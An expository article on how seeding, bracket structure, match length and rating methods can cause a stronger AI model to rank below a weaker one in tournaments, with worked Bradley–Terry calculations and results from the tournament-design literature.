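# Can a stronger AI model rank below a weaker one because of its bracket? Seeding, play-off paths and pairwise ratings in model tournaments

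## What it means for one model to rank below another in a tournament

Researchers increasingly compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by setting them against each other instead of giving each one the same exam. Two models play chess or poker, or both answer the same question and a judge picks the better answer. Many such contests produce a ranking, which depends partly on which models met. In a knock-out tournament, a stronger model can rank below a weaker one. One reason is luck, since the better side does not win every match. The other is the draw, which fixes in advance which opponents each entrant can meet and may give the weaker of two entrants the easier route. In the worst cases, the weaker one would win the title more often even if the organisers reran the whole event a million times.

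Most of the theory comes from sport and chess. It also applies to AI models because the only information it requires about a match is each side's chance of winning. *On Tournament Design* (Fried, 2024), a Harvard thesis, traces the subject to the psychologist Thurstone, who in 1927 studied how people rank objects when they can examine only two at a time. David's standard 1963 book, *The Method of Paired Comparisons*, still described a match as a single judge choosing between two objects, which is roughly how people now grade chatbots.

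### Four formats

In a knock-out, the loser of each match leaves and the winner plays on until one entrant remains. The bracket is the fixed tree that determines which winners meet. *Tournament design*, a review of the field by Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), uses nested parentheses to write brackets: ((1,4),(2,3)) means that 1 plays 4, 2 plays 3, and the two winners meet in the final. A bracket is balanced if every entrant must win the same number of matches to take the title, which is possible only when the number of entrants is a power of two. Seeding means placing entrants in the bracket according to a prior ranking. Under standard seeding, seeds 1 and 2 can meet only in the final, and 1 opens against the lowest seed. With eight entrants, one half holds 1 v 8 and 4 v 5, and the other holds 2 v 7 and 3 v 6. An entrant's path is the sequence of opponents it could face.

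Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena in 2025 with a chess knock-out among AI models. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) uses a knock-out on a much smaller scale, among rival answers to a single question. The answers are paired at random, a language model scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one advances.

In a round robin every entrant plays every other, so the ranking doesn't depend on the draw. But a round robin needs many more matches than a knock-out. With n entrants there are n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so 18 models make 153, compared with 17 matches in a knock-out, and each pairing may need many games to give an informative result.

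In the Swiss system, everyone plays a fixed, fairly small number of rounds, nobody is eliminated, and in each round the organisers pair entrants with similar scores who have not yet met. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, credit the idea to a Swiss teacher, Julius Müller, and date its first use to a chess tournament in 1895. It has become popular for comparing AI models because it takes fewer games than a full round robin. *PsychePass* (2026), which compares models as therapists, uses four Swiss rounds because a full round robin gets too expensive, and *HumorRank* (2026) uses Swiss pairings to compare models' jokes. Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *TextCraft*, put 18 models through ten Swiss rounds of a text-based strategy game, with ten games per pairing and 900 games in total.

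In continuous rating, models join as companies release them, and results keep arriving with no final round. A statistical procedure turns all the results so far into one number per model. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. Game Arena now uses continuous rating too, and Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe its standing leaderboard over ten games in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*. Instead of a bracket, a rule called matchmaking determines which two models meet next.

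### Strength as a number

Write p<sub>ij</sub> for the win probability of i against j, the chance that i beats j in a single match. Leaving draws aside, p<sub>ij</sub> + p<sub>ji</sub> = 1. The usual way to get from strengths to win probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant i a positive strength γ<sub>i</sub> and sets

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

A model with twice the strength of its opponent therefore wins two games in three. Leaderboards mostly show strengths on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The conversion is R = 400 log<sub>10</sub> γ, so strengths of 2 to 1 are about 120 Elo points apart, and a 400-point gap gives the stronger model odds of ten to one. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model to zero and Artiles and colleagues set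 the average to zero, so a rating of 300 on one board can't be compared with 300 on the other.

Ranking by rating can differ from ranking by wins whenever entrants face different opponents, as they do in a Swiss system. In the TextCraft tournament, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 won 51 of its 100 games and came ninth, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won 49 and came fifth. Sol had played all four of the models that finished above it. Sonnet had played only one of those four, and had lost to Sol by nine games to one. Ranking by wins would have wrongly placed Sonnet above Sol. Whether one model ranks below another therefore depends on both the results and the rule used to turn them into a ranking.

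### What "stronger" has to mean

Bradley–Terry is a specific formula, and most theorems about brackets need something weaker. Number the entrants from strongest to weakest. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that a stronger entrant does at least as well as a weaker one against every possible opponent:

$$\text{if } i < j, \text{ then } p_{ik} \ge p_{jk} \text{ for every } k.$$

Setting k = j, and counting an entrant's chance against itself as one half, shows that the stronger of two entrants is never the underdog when they meet. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition, because γ/(γ + γ<sub>k</sub>) increases with γ, but not every model that satisfies it is Bradley–Terry. Some simulations in *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) use a rule under which each step in the true ranking adds ten percentage points, so the best player beats the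 second-best 60% of the time and the third-best 70%. This rule satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but isn't Bradley–Terry, under which two successive 60% edges would combine to about 69%.

Rock-paper-scissors breaks the condition completely, since no ordering of the three is consistent with who beats whom. AI models may behave a little like this. In the TextCraft results, GPT-5.6 Luna beat DeepSeek V4 Pro 7–3, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Qwen3.8-27B 6–4, and Qwen3.8-27B beat Luna 9–1. The 6–4 result is very weak evidence over only ten games. The 9–1 result is harder to attribute to chance, because the fitted ratings make Luna a slight favourite in that pairing and put the probability of so heavy a defeat below one in 300. However, an occasional result this unlikely is to be expected among the tournament's 90 pairings. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) notes that human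 votes on chatbots also contain such loops. It applied a standard consistency test to two sets of votes, one of them 244,978 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and found the inconsistencies statistically insignificant.

The condition seems to be a decent approximation for models, and the theory depends heavily on it. If it fails for a particular pair, there may be no fact about which model is stronger, in which case no format can rank them in the wrong order.

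### Upsets, title chances and expected places

Take four models with Bradley–Terry strengths 10, 9, 8 and 1, and play a knock-out with the standard bracket ((1,4),(2,3)). If the seeds are right, the strongest model opens against the weakest. Suppose instead that the ranking made beforehand has one mistake and puts the second-strongest model last. Now 10 opens against 9, and 8 gets the weakest model. Multiplying out the win probabilities gives these chances of the title:

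| Strength | Seeds correct | One model misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 31% |
| 9 | 27% | 27% |
| 8 | 23% | 41% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

Even with correct seeds, the strongest model fails to win the tournament slightly more than half the time, and each time a weaker model finishes above it. Such an upset in one event is not a fault of the format, because noisy matches produce upsets under any format. Longer matches produce fewer. A model that wins two-thirds of its games loses a single game 33% of the time, but it loses a ten-game match only about 8% of the time and ties a further 14%.

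In the right-hand column, the model of strength 8 has a 41% chance of the title before the first game, and the model of strength 10 has 31%. Repeating the event many times with the same bracket would show the weaker model winning more often. A format that gives the stronger entrant a lower chance of the title has failed, at least with those seeds.

A stronger entrant can also have a worse expected finishing place. In the misplaced bracket, if the two losing semi-finalists share third and fourth and count as 3.5 each, the model of strength 10 finishes at 2.4 on average and the model of strength 8 at 1.8. This too is a failure of the format, and it may be the more important one for leaderboards, since most models on a leaderboard are not competing for first place and people still want to know whether the sixth is better than the ninth. Knock-outs don't produce a full order. Sziklai and colleagues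 had to add matches among the eliminated players to get one, so the first-round losers in a field of 32 played on for places 17 to 32.

When a weaker model ranks above a stronger one, the results of a single tournament cannot show whether the cause was an ordinary upset or a bracket that favored the weaker model. Telling these apart requires a calculation like the one above, or a simulation that replays the tournament many times with known strengths.

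### Monotone formats

A format is monotone if a stronger entrant never has a lower chance of winning the tournament than a weaker one. If entrants are again numbered from strongest to weakest, and W<sub>i</sub> is entrant i's chance of winning the tournament, this means W<sub>i</sub> ≥ W<sub>j</sub> whenever i < j.

The definition doesn't specify which win probabilities it must hold for. Fried calls a format "monotonic" for one list of teams if the inequality holds for that list, and "ordered" if it holds for every list that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The stricter condition is the useful one, because an organiser may have a fair idea of the order of the entrants but will hardly ever know the exact win probabilities. *League competitions and fairness* (Arlegi and Dimitrov, 2023) gives that reason for requiring its own version, "monotonicity in strength", to hold for all win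 probabilities that fit the order. Horen and Riezman proved in 1985 that the four-entrant bracket with correct standard seeding meets the stricter condition. The eight-entrant bracket with standard seeding does not, even if every seed is correct, so careless seeding is not the only source of the problem.

(The word has another meaning in the same literature. In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) a tournament is monotone if no competitor can improve its chances by losing a match on purpose. That is a question about incentives, and a separate one.)

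The proofs number entrants by true strength, whereas organisers can only number them by seed. The two orders agree only if the seeds are right, and in the example above, misplacing one model was enough to break a bracket that is monotone when they are. Arlegi and Dimitrov's axiom has a weak form, which requires that at least one placement of the entrants keeps the order, and a strong form, which requires that every placement does. The four-entrant bracket satisfies only the weak form, so organisers must already know the true order to be sure of preserving it. In professional sport, the seeds usually come from the standings at the end of a season, which are only a proxy for strength. A newly released AI model may not have even that much of a record. A format that reliably favours high seeds will also reliably favour the wrong entrant when the seeds are wrong.

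### Fairness or accuracy?

Tournament researchers treat monotonicity as a matter of both fairness and efficacy, which is a tournament's ability to reveal the true but hidden order of the entrants. It seems unfair for an entrant to be worse off than a weaker rival before play begins. Devriesere and colleagues call the principle that rules this out order preservation, and list it alongside equal treatment of all entrants as one of the field's two main principles of fairness. Their review nevertheless discusses monotonicity under efficacy, on the grounds that organisers mainly want it so that the results will reflect real strength.

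For AI models, the efficacy reading seems the natural one, because people run benchmarks to find out which model is better. Efficacy is different from monotonicity, however. Drawing the champion at random is perfectly monotone, since every entrant has the same chance, but it reveals nothing about their strength. A format might also crown the best model nearly every time and still give the fourth-best a better chance than the third. Researchers who simulate tournaments therefore track several quantities. Csató and Sziklai record how often the strongest team wins, how often it finishes in the top three, the average true rank of the winner, and the distance between the final table and the true order. Sziklai and colleagues count inversions, the pairs in which a weaker player finishes above a stronger one. All of these measures reflect both luck and the format's structure, so a poor score shows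 that a format is inaccurate but not that it favours weaker entrants.

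## How a bracket gives the weaker of two models the better chance

Anyone who knows the win probabilities can calculate each entrant's exact chance of winning the tournament without simulation, and so separate the effect of the bracket from luck.

### The recursion

A bracket consists of two halves, each of which is a smaller bracket with a winner of its own, and the halves divide in the same way until only single entrants remain. Write W<sub>i</sub>(S) for the chance that entrant i wins the sub-bracket S. An entrant alone in its sub-bracket has already won it, so its chance there is 1. If S joins two halves L and R, and i starts in L, then

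$$W_i(S) = W_i(L)\sum_{j \in R} W_j(R)\,p_{ij}.$$

The first factor is i's chance of reaching the last match of S. The sum is i's average chance of winning that match, with each possible opponent weighted by its chance of winning the other half. Applying the formula round by round, starting with the first, gives each model's chance of winning the tournament.

The formula assumes that results are independent, so winning one match doesn't affect how well a model does in the next. This assumption fits language models better than tennis players, who get tired. The formula takes little computation because any two entrants can meet at only one point in a bracket. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues note in *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments* that the computation grows with the square of the number of entrants. The 128 players at Wimbledon make only 8,128 pairs.

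The weights in the sum matter because most opponents who survive to a late round are strong. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves a version of this for Bradley–Terry strengths and a random draw, showing that an entrant's opponent in any round tends to be at least as strong as one picked at random from the rest of the field. With a fixed bracket, the effect differs between entrants because one may not meet the strongest survivor until the final, while another has to play it earlier.

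### Four models, three brackets

For example, four models, A, B, C and D, might have Bradley–Terry strengths of 8, 4, 3 and 1. A would then beat B two times in three, C eight times in eleven and D eight times in nine. B would beat C four times in seven, equivalent to a gap of 50 Elo points, and D four times in five. C would beat D three times in four.

Now play the bracket ((A,B),(C,D)). B reaches the final if it beats A, which has a chance of 1/3. Its opponent there is C with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4, so B's average chance of winning the final is 3/4 × 4/7 + 1/4 × 4/5, or about 0.629. Multiplying by 1/3 gives B a 21.0% chance of the title. The same steps for all four models are

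$$\begin{aligned}
W_A &= \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{8}{11}+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\right) = 0.667 \times 0.768 = 0.512\\
W_B &= \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\right) = 0.333 \times 0.629 = 0.210\\
W_C &= \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{11}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7}\right) = 0.750 \times 0.325 = 0.244\\
W_D &= \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\right) = 0.250 \times 0.141 = 0.035
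\end{aligned}$$

C wins the title more often than B, although B is better than C against every opponent and beats C when they meet. B is nearly twice as likely as C to win a final it reaches, partly because it never faces A there. But C reaches the final 75% of the time and B only 33%, which more than makes up for C's lower chance of winning it.

In the bracket ((A,D),(B,C)), A opens against the weakest model and B has to play C:

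$$\begin{aligned}
W_A &= \tfrac{8}{9}\left(\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot\tfrac{8}{11}\right) = 0.889 \times 0.693 = 0.616\\
W_B &= \tfrac{4}{7}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\right) = 0.571 \times 0.385 = 0.220\\
W_C &= \tfrac{3}{7}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{3}{11}+\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\right) = 0.429 \times 0.326 = 0.140\\
W_D &= \tfrac{1}{9}\left(\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.111 \times 0.221 = 0.025
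\end{aligned}$$

The chances now follow the strengths. Four entrants allow only one other bracket, ((A,C),(B,D)), and the same method gives the last row of this table:

| Bracket | A (8) | B (4) | C (3) | D (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((A,B),(C,D)) | 51.2% | 21.0% | 24.4% | 3.5% |
| ((A,D),(B,C)) | 61.6% | 22.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% |
| ((A,C),(B,D)) | 51.7% | 31.9% | 13.4% | 3.0% |

B and C swap places between the first and last rows, so comparing those rows separates the effect of place from the effect of strength. Opening against D instead of A raises either model's chance by about 11 percentage points. In either place, B's chance is about 7.5 points higher than C's. C therefore has the better chance in the first bracket, because its easier opening match outweighs B's greater strength.

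In the first two rows, B's chance falls by only one point from the good bracket to the bad one. A's falls by ten points because A now opens against B instead of D, and nearly all of C's gain comes from that drop. B and C end up in the wrong order mainly because C's chance rises.

With the other strengths fixed, C has a better chance than B in the first bracket once C's strength exceeds about 2.7. At that strength, B still beats C 60% of the time, a gap of about 70 Elo points, so the anomaly isn't confined to near-ties.

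### Longer matches

An obvious remedy is to play more games per match, so that the better model wins more reliably. A model that wins a single game with probability p, and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, wins a best-of-five match with probability

$$p^3\,(1 + 3q + 6q^2),$$

where the three terms cover wins by 3–0, 3–1 and 3–2. This raises A's chance against B from 67% to 79%, and C's chance against D from 75% to 90%. Both changes are what longer matches are for, and both of them hurt B's position relative to C. B now reaches the final 21% of the time, and C reaches it 90% of the time.

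| Match in ((A,B),(C,D)) | B in final | C in final | B wins title | C wins title | B's average place | C's average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 33% | 75% | 21.0% | 24.4% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Best of five | 21% | 90% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Best of eleven | 12% | 97% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 3.2 | 2.0 |

(The average places again count each losing semi-finalist as 3.5.)

C wins more titles than B in matches up to best of nine. From best of eleven, B is narrowly ahead, because C now nearly always meets A in the final and hardly ever beats it. By then the difference matters little, since A takes 83% of the titles. C's average place remains better than B's at every match length, even though B is the stronger model, and the gap widens as matches get longer. With endlessly long matches, A would always finish first, C second, and B level with D.

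Longer matches make the best model more likely to win. In this bad bracket, A's title chance rises from 51% with single games to 70% with best of five, which is more than the 62% it gets from single games in the good bracket. Similarly, a 1960 comparison of four-entrant formats, listed by Devriesere and colleagues, found that a best-of-three knock-out was the most likely to crown the best player. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (Efremenko, Molter and Zehavi, 2025) studies repeated games as a defence against bribery. If organisers play each game 2k + 1 times and let the majority decide, a briber who can alter k results cannot knock out an entrant who would otherwise beat everyone, but this guarantee, too, covers only the strongest entrant.

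Lewis Carroll's 1883 pamphlet *The True Method of Assigning Prizes* works out who gets the prizes in a knock-out of 32 players if the better player always wins. It was prompted by a lawn tennis player who had lost early and then watched an inferior player collect second prize. The best player gets the first prize. The second-best gets the second prize only if the draw puts them in the opposite half from the best, and 16 of the 31 remaining places are in that half, so the chance is 16/31. If the organisers happened to place the players in the bracket in order of merit, the 17th best would take second prize. Carroll concluded that every prize except the first was "entirely unmeaning".

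His assumption rules out upsets, yet the lower places still come out wrong nearly half the time. The draw therefore affects who wins the title only when upsets are possible, but it can distort the lower places even without them. When a knock-out is used to rank models, playing more games per match will make the winner more credible, but the runner-up's position will depend on the draw almost as much as before.

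### How a sensible organiser arrives at the bad bracket

Standard seeding produces the bracket ((A,B),(C,D)) if the pre-tournament ranking is A, C, D, B. Seed 1 plays seed 4, so A plays B, and seed 2 plays seed 3, so C plays D. Nobody who knew the models' strengths would choose this bracket, but the organisers have followed the rule correctly and given their top seed the opponent they believed was weakest.

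With four entrants there are 24 possible rankings and three brackets, and each bracket comes from eight of the rankings. In this example, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking does no harm. If B and C are swapped, the seeds produce the same good bracket as before. If A and B, or C and D, are swapped, the bracket is ((A,C),(B,D)), where the title chances also follow the strengths. It takes an error of at least two places in one model's rank to give a weaker model the better chance. This happens if B drops to fourth, or if the ranking is C, A, B, D, where C has moved to the top and the other three are in the right order.

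An error of that size can be unintentional. The ranking may come from a different task, an older version of one of the models, or too few games. Suppose the organisers seed the four models by a quick round robin, with one game for each pair, and draw lots to separate models with equal scores. A calculation over all 64 possible sets of results gives a 24% chance of the bad bracket. Drawing the bracket itself by lot would give a 33% chance, so the six games reduce the risk only slightly.

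How many games would be enough? B beats C with probability 4/7, which is only 1/14 above an even chance. For a 95% confidence interval around an observed win rate of 4/7 to exclude one half, the number of games n has to satisfy

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}} < \frac{1}{14},$$

which gives about 190 games. Even that is optimistic. The observed rate will fall below 4/7 about as often as above it, so a test of 190 games separates the two models only about half the time. Doing so four times in five takes about 380. The knock-out that follows has three games in it.

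The organisers can avoid the bad bracket without telling B from C, since swapping those two does no harm. They only need to avoid placing B below D or C above A, and by the same rough formula each of those comparisons takes between ten and twenty games. The 190 games are needed for a correct ranking, which a knock-out like this one doesn't require for its seeding. But this field has one very weak model and one clearly strong one. When several models are close in strength, it takes far more games to keep each of them within a place or two of its correct seed. With eight or more entrants, even correct seeds are not always enough.

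### Choosing the bracket on purpose

In the table of three brackets, C's chance of winning is nearly twice as high under ((A,B),(C,D)) as under either alternative, so a supporter of C would choose that bracket. A supporter of B would choose ((A,C),(B,D)), and a supporter of A would choose ((A,D),(B,C)).

Computer scientists call the general question the tournament fixing problem. Vu, Altman and Shoham, in *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments*, asked how an organiser who knows every win probability can design a tournament that maximises a chosen entrant's chance of the title. Most later work uses a simpler version in which the organiser knows for certain who would win each possible match. The question is then whether any balanced bracket makes the favourite champion. ("Favourite" here means the entrant the organiser prefers, who may be quite weak.)

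If every pairing has a fixed winner, the upsets that put C ahead of B cannot happen. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* that if the results also contain no loops, only the entrant that beats everyone can win, whatever the bracket. Someone rigging the bracket therefore needs some results that run against the general order.

In the TextCraft results, GPT-5.6 Luna beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Qwen3.8-27B, and Qwen3.8-27B beat Luna. If those results were certain to repeat and a fourth model lost to all three, the organiser of a four-model bracket could make any of the three champion by giving it the opening match against the fourth model. For example, if Luna gets that match, DeepSeek eliminates Qwen, the one model Luna can't beat, and Luna then beats DeepSeek in the final.

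The method is similar in larger fields, where the entrant the fixer favours needs others that it can beat and that can beat the opponents it would lose to. Researchers call an entrant a king if, for every opponent that beats it, some third entrant loses to the king and beats that opponent. Vassilevska Williams proved in 2010 that a king who beats at least half of the field can always win under some bracket. In the first round, the fixer pairs the king with an entrant it beats, and uses as many as possible of the others it beats to knock out entrants it would lose to. This leaves the king in at least as good a position for the next round, and the fixer repeats the procedure until the final. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) extends this result to a much broader set of conditions. It also shows that the entrant with the most wins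 in a round robin can always win under at least one bracket, though it may still lose under another.

The same paper shows how common upsets must be before any entrant could become champion. In its model the entrants have a true order, and each weaker entrant beats each stronger one with the same small probability p. If p is at least on the order of (ln n)/n, where n is the number of entrants, it is almost certain in a large field that every entrant, even the weakest, has some bracket that makes it champion. This threshold shrinks towards zero as the field grows. It can't be much lower, because a champion must win log<sub>2</sub> n matches and so must be able to beat at least that many opponents.

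The difficulty of finding the right bracket may protect a tournament. With n entrants there are n!/2<sup>n−1</sup> different draws, and Aziz and colleagues put the number for Wimbledon at about 2 × 10<sup>177</sup>. They also proved that the fixing problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods*, show that the problem stays hard even when removing a single result would take the favourite out of every loop.

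These results describe the worst case in large fields, and they don't protect a tournament of AI models from a fixed draw. Eight entrants allow 315 draws, and a laptop can run the recursion on all of them in well under a second. Sixteen entrants allow about 639 million, still few enough to search exhaustively. The main difficulty for a fixer is knowing the win probabilities, but anyone who has already run a large round robin among the models has good estimates of them.

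Seeding is a more practical obstacle, because it rules out many brackets. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) studies the kind of rule used in professional tennis, where a tournament of 32 may have eight seeded players. The top two cannot meet before the final, no two of the top four before the semi-finals, and no two of the eight before the quarter-finals. Organisers can choose any bracket within those limits. Under such a rule, a king that beats all but one of its opponents may still be unable to win under any allowed bracket.

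In their example, the favourite, x, loses only to z, and z loses only to y. Without seeds, the organiser would let y eliminate z early, and x would win. If y and z are the top two seeds, they can't meet before the final. Nobody else can beat z, so z always reaches the final, and x loses if it gets there too.

They prove the opposite for random results. Even when half the field is seeded, every entrant very probably still has a winning bracket. The theorem requires each entrant to have at least a 160(ln n)/n chance of winning each match it might play, where n is the number of entrants. With fewer than about 2,500 entrants, this minimum is more than one half, which is impossible because two opponents can't both have a better than even chance of winning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to an event with eight or sixteen models, but it does show that seeds don't make large tournaments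 safe from fixing in general.

In the four-model example, seeding A and B as the top two keeps them apart until the final. This excludes ((A,B),(C,D)), and the best remaining bracket for C gives it a 14% chance. But the rule depends on accurate seeds. If the organisers believe that A and C are the two best models, it excludes ((A,C),(B,D)) and still allows ((A,B),(C,D)). Full standard seeding leaves the organisers no choice of bracket once the ranking exists. Anyone who wanted to help C would have to influence the ranking, for example by taking the seeds from a benchmark on which B does badly.

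## When seeding or a random draw keeps the stronger model ahead

The bad bracket for four models came from a wrong ranking. With correct seeds, the standard bracket is monotone for four entrants. For eight, no fixed placement in a balanced bracket is monotone, including the standard one. A random draw is monotone if the bracket is balanced.

### Four entrants

Horen and Riezman (1985), in *Comparing Draws for Single Elimination Tournaments*, established the four-entrant result, and Edwards (1991), in *The combinatorial theory of single-elimination tournaments*, wrote out a proof. Seeds 2 and 3 are easy to compare. They open against each other, the winner faces the same possible finalists, and seed 2 has at least as good a chance in both matches. Seeds 1 and 2 have different paths, so comparing them takes some algebra:

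$$\begin{aligned}
W_1 &= p_{14}\,p_{23}\,p_{12} + p_{14}\,p_{32}\,p_{13}\\
W_2 &= p_{14}\,p_{23}\,p_{21} + p_{41}\,p_{23}\,p_{24}
\end{aligned}$$

The first term in each line covers a final between seeds 1 and 2, which seed 1 wins at least half the time. The second terms cover the finals where seed 1 meets seed 3, after seed 3 upsets seed 2, and where seed 2 meets seed 4, after seed 4 upsets seed 1. The first upset is at least as likely as the second (p<sub>32</sub> ≥ p<sub>41</sub>). The other factors also favour seed 1, since p<sub>14</sub> ≥ p<sub>24</sub> and p<sub>13</sub> ≥ p<sub>23</sub>. So W<sub>1</sub> ≥ W<sub>2</sub>, and a similar pairing of terms puts seed 3 ahead of seed 4.

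The other two brackets can give a lower seed a better chance of the title than a higher seed. Suppose the top three entrants are even with each other and always beat the fourth. Whoever opens against the fourth is certain to reach the final and wins the title half the time, while the other two have a 25% chance each. Only seed 1 can open against the fourth without upsetting the order. Groh, Moldovanu and colleagues arrived at the same bracket from a model in which entrants choose how much effort to put into each match.

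### Eight entrants with every seed correct

Suppose eight models play in the standard bracket. Seed 1 beats each of the others 90% of the time, and the other seven are equally strong.

| Seed | Chance of the title |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4.4% each |
| 4, 5 | 3.5% each |
| 8 | 2.5% |

Seeds 6 and 7 have a better chance of winning the title than seeds 4 and 5. Seed 5 wins its opening match half the time and then meets the winner of 1 v 8, which is seed 1 90% of the time. Its chance of winning that semi-final is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, and it has a 50% chance in the final, so its chance of the title is 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 3.5%. Seed 6 cannot meet seed 1 before the final, which seed 6 reaches a quarter of the time. Seed 1 has to win two matches to get there, which it does 81% of the time. Seed 6's chance of winning the final is therefore 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.176,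 and its chance of the title is 0.25 × 0.176 = 4.4%.

The figure of 90% isn't special. If seed 1 beats each of the others with probability a, the recursion gives

$$W_6 - W_5 = \tfrac{1}{4}\,a\,(1-a)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

which is positive for every a between one half and one. The difference is largest, at about 1.2 percentage points, when a is about 0.79.

So far seeds 5 and 6 are equally strong, so the bracket gives equal models different title chances but doesn't yet favour a weaker one. It does if seed 5 is very slightly stronger. Each title chance is a sum of products of win probabilities, so a tiny change in those probabilities changes it too little to close a gap of 0.9 percentage points. For example, suppose seed 1 still beats each opponent 90% of the time and the other seven seeds are 10 Elo points apart, so that each is a 51.4% favourite against the next. Seed 6 still wins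 the title 3.8% of the time and seed 5 only 3.4%. With gaps of 20 points, seed 5 is ahead, at 3.3% to seed 6's 3.1%.

A reversal among the middle seeds may not bother anyone who only cares about the champion. But the top seed can suffer as well. Geunes, Smith and Prince (2013) describe a field in which the best five teams are comparable and much better than the other three. Give the five a Bradley–Terry strength of 4 and the three a strength of 1, so that a strong entrant beats a weak one 80% of the time. Seeds 1 and 2 both open against a weak opponent. In the semi-final, seed 1 always meets a strong one, because seeds 4 and 5 have played each other. Seed 2 meets seed 3 or, one time in five, seed 6, which is weak. The chances of reaching the final are

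$$\begin{aligned}
\text{seed 1:}\quad & 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.400\\
\text{seed 2:}\quad & 0.8 \times (0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.448
\end{aligned}$$

Seed 2 also wins the title more often than seed 1, by 22.9% to 21.2%. Seed 1 would need to be about 10 Elo points stronger than the other four to win the title as often as seed 2, and about 30 points stronger to reach the final as often.

A similar pattern appears in US college basketball, where the national championship uses regional brackets of 16 teams with standard seeding. The winner of 8 v 9 nearly always meets seed 1 in the second round. Seeds 10 and 11 open against the stronger seeds 7 and 6, but their next opponent is usually seed 2 or seed 3. Baumann and colleagues found in 2010 that seeds 10 and 11 win more matches on average than seeds 8 and 9. Karpov (2015), in *A theory of knockout tournament seedings*, explains that the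 easier second round outweighs the harder first one. In a made-up but plausible example, a team with a 50% chance of winning its opening match and a 15% chance of then beating seed 1 has a 7.5% chance of getting through both rounds. A team with chances of 40% and 30% has a 12% chance.

A committee decides these seeds, so some of the pattern could come from teams being seeded wrongly. But the pattern appears where the theory predicts it. Seeds 8 and 9 in a bracket of 16 are one match away from the favourite, as seeds 4 and 5 are in a bracket of eight.

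### Why no other fixed placement works

Horen and Riezman also showed that with eight entrants in a balanced bracket, no placement is monotone for all win probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Edwards independently reached the same result. The argument below follows Edwards in giving the weaker entrants a negligible chance of winning, then examining the bracket that remains.

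Suppose that the top k entrants are even with each other and always beat the rest. Each of the k then has a title chance of one half multiplied by itself once for every top-k opponent it has to beat. Different values of k restrict the placement in different ways:

- With k = 6, two of the six need one real win fewer than the others, thanks to seeds 7 and 8. They have 25% each and the other four have 12.5%, so these two must be seeds 1 and 2.
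- With k = 3, one of the three has to beat only one of the others and has a 50% chance. This must be seed 1. Together with the previous condition, it forces seeds 1 and 2 into opposite halves, opening against 7 and 8, with seed 3 in the same half as seed 2.
- With k = 5, whoever opens against seed 6 has 25%, and the two remaining entrants have 12.5%. So seed 6 must open against seed 3, which leaves 4 v 5 in the half of seed 1.

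The only brackets left are the standard one and the same bracket with seeds 7 and 8 swapped. The field with five strong entrants and three weak ones rules out both, because seed 2 has a better chance than seed 1 there. All these fields are Bradley–Terry fields or limits of them, so even under the Bradley–Terry model, no fixed bracket always keeps the stronger entrant ahead.

Horen and Riezman conjectured that every bracket of 16 or more can also favour a weaker entrant over a stronger one, and Edwards proved it. Every such bracket contains brackets of eight, and if part of a bracket can favour a weaker entrant, so can the whole. The proof uses win probabilities that make the two entrants equally likely to beat any opponent from outside their part, so the one more likely to win that part is also more likely to win the title.

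The results above are for a placement that has to work for every list of win probabilities. An organiser who knows the probabilities can do better. In the field with one dominant model and seven nearly equal ones, the bracket (((1,8),(6,7)),((2,5),(3,4))) preserves the order because it puts the weakest models in the dominant model's half. But if the top six models are even and the last two always lose to them, the same bracket gives seed 6 a 25% chance of the title and seed 2 only 12.5%.

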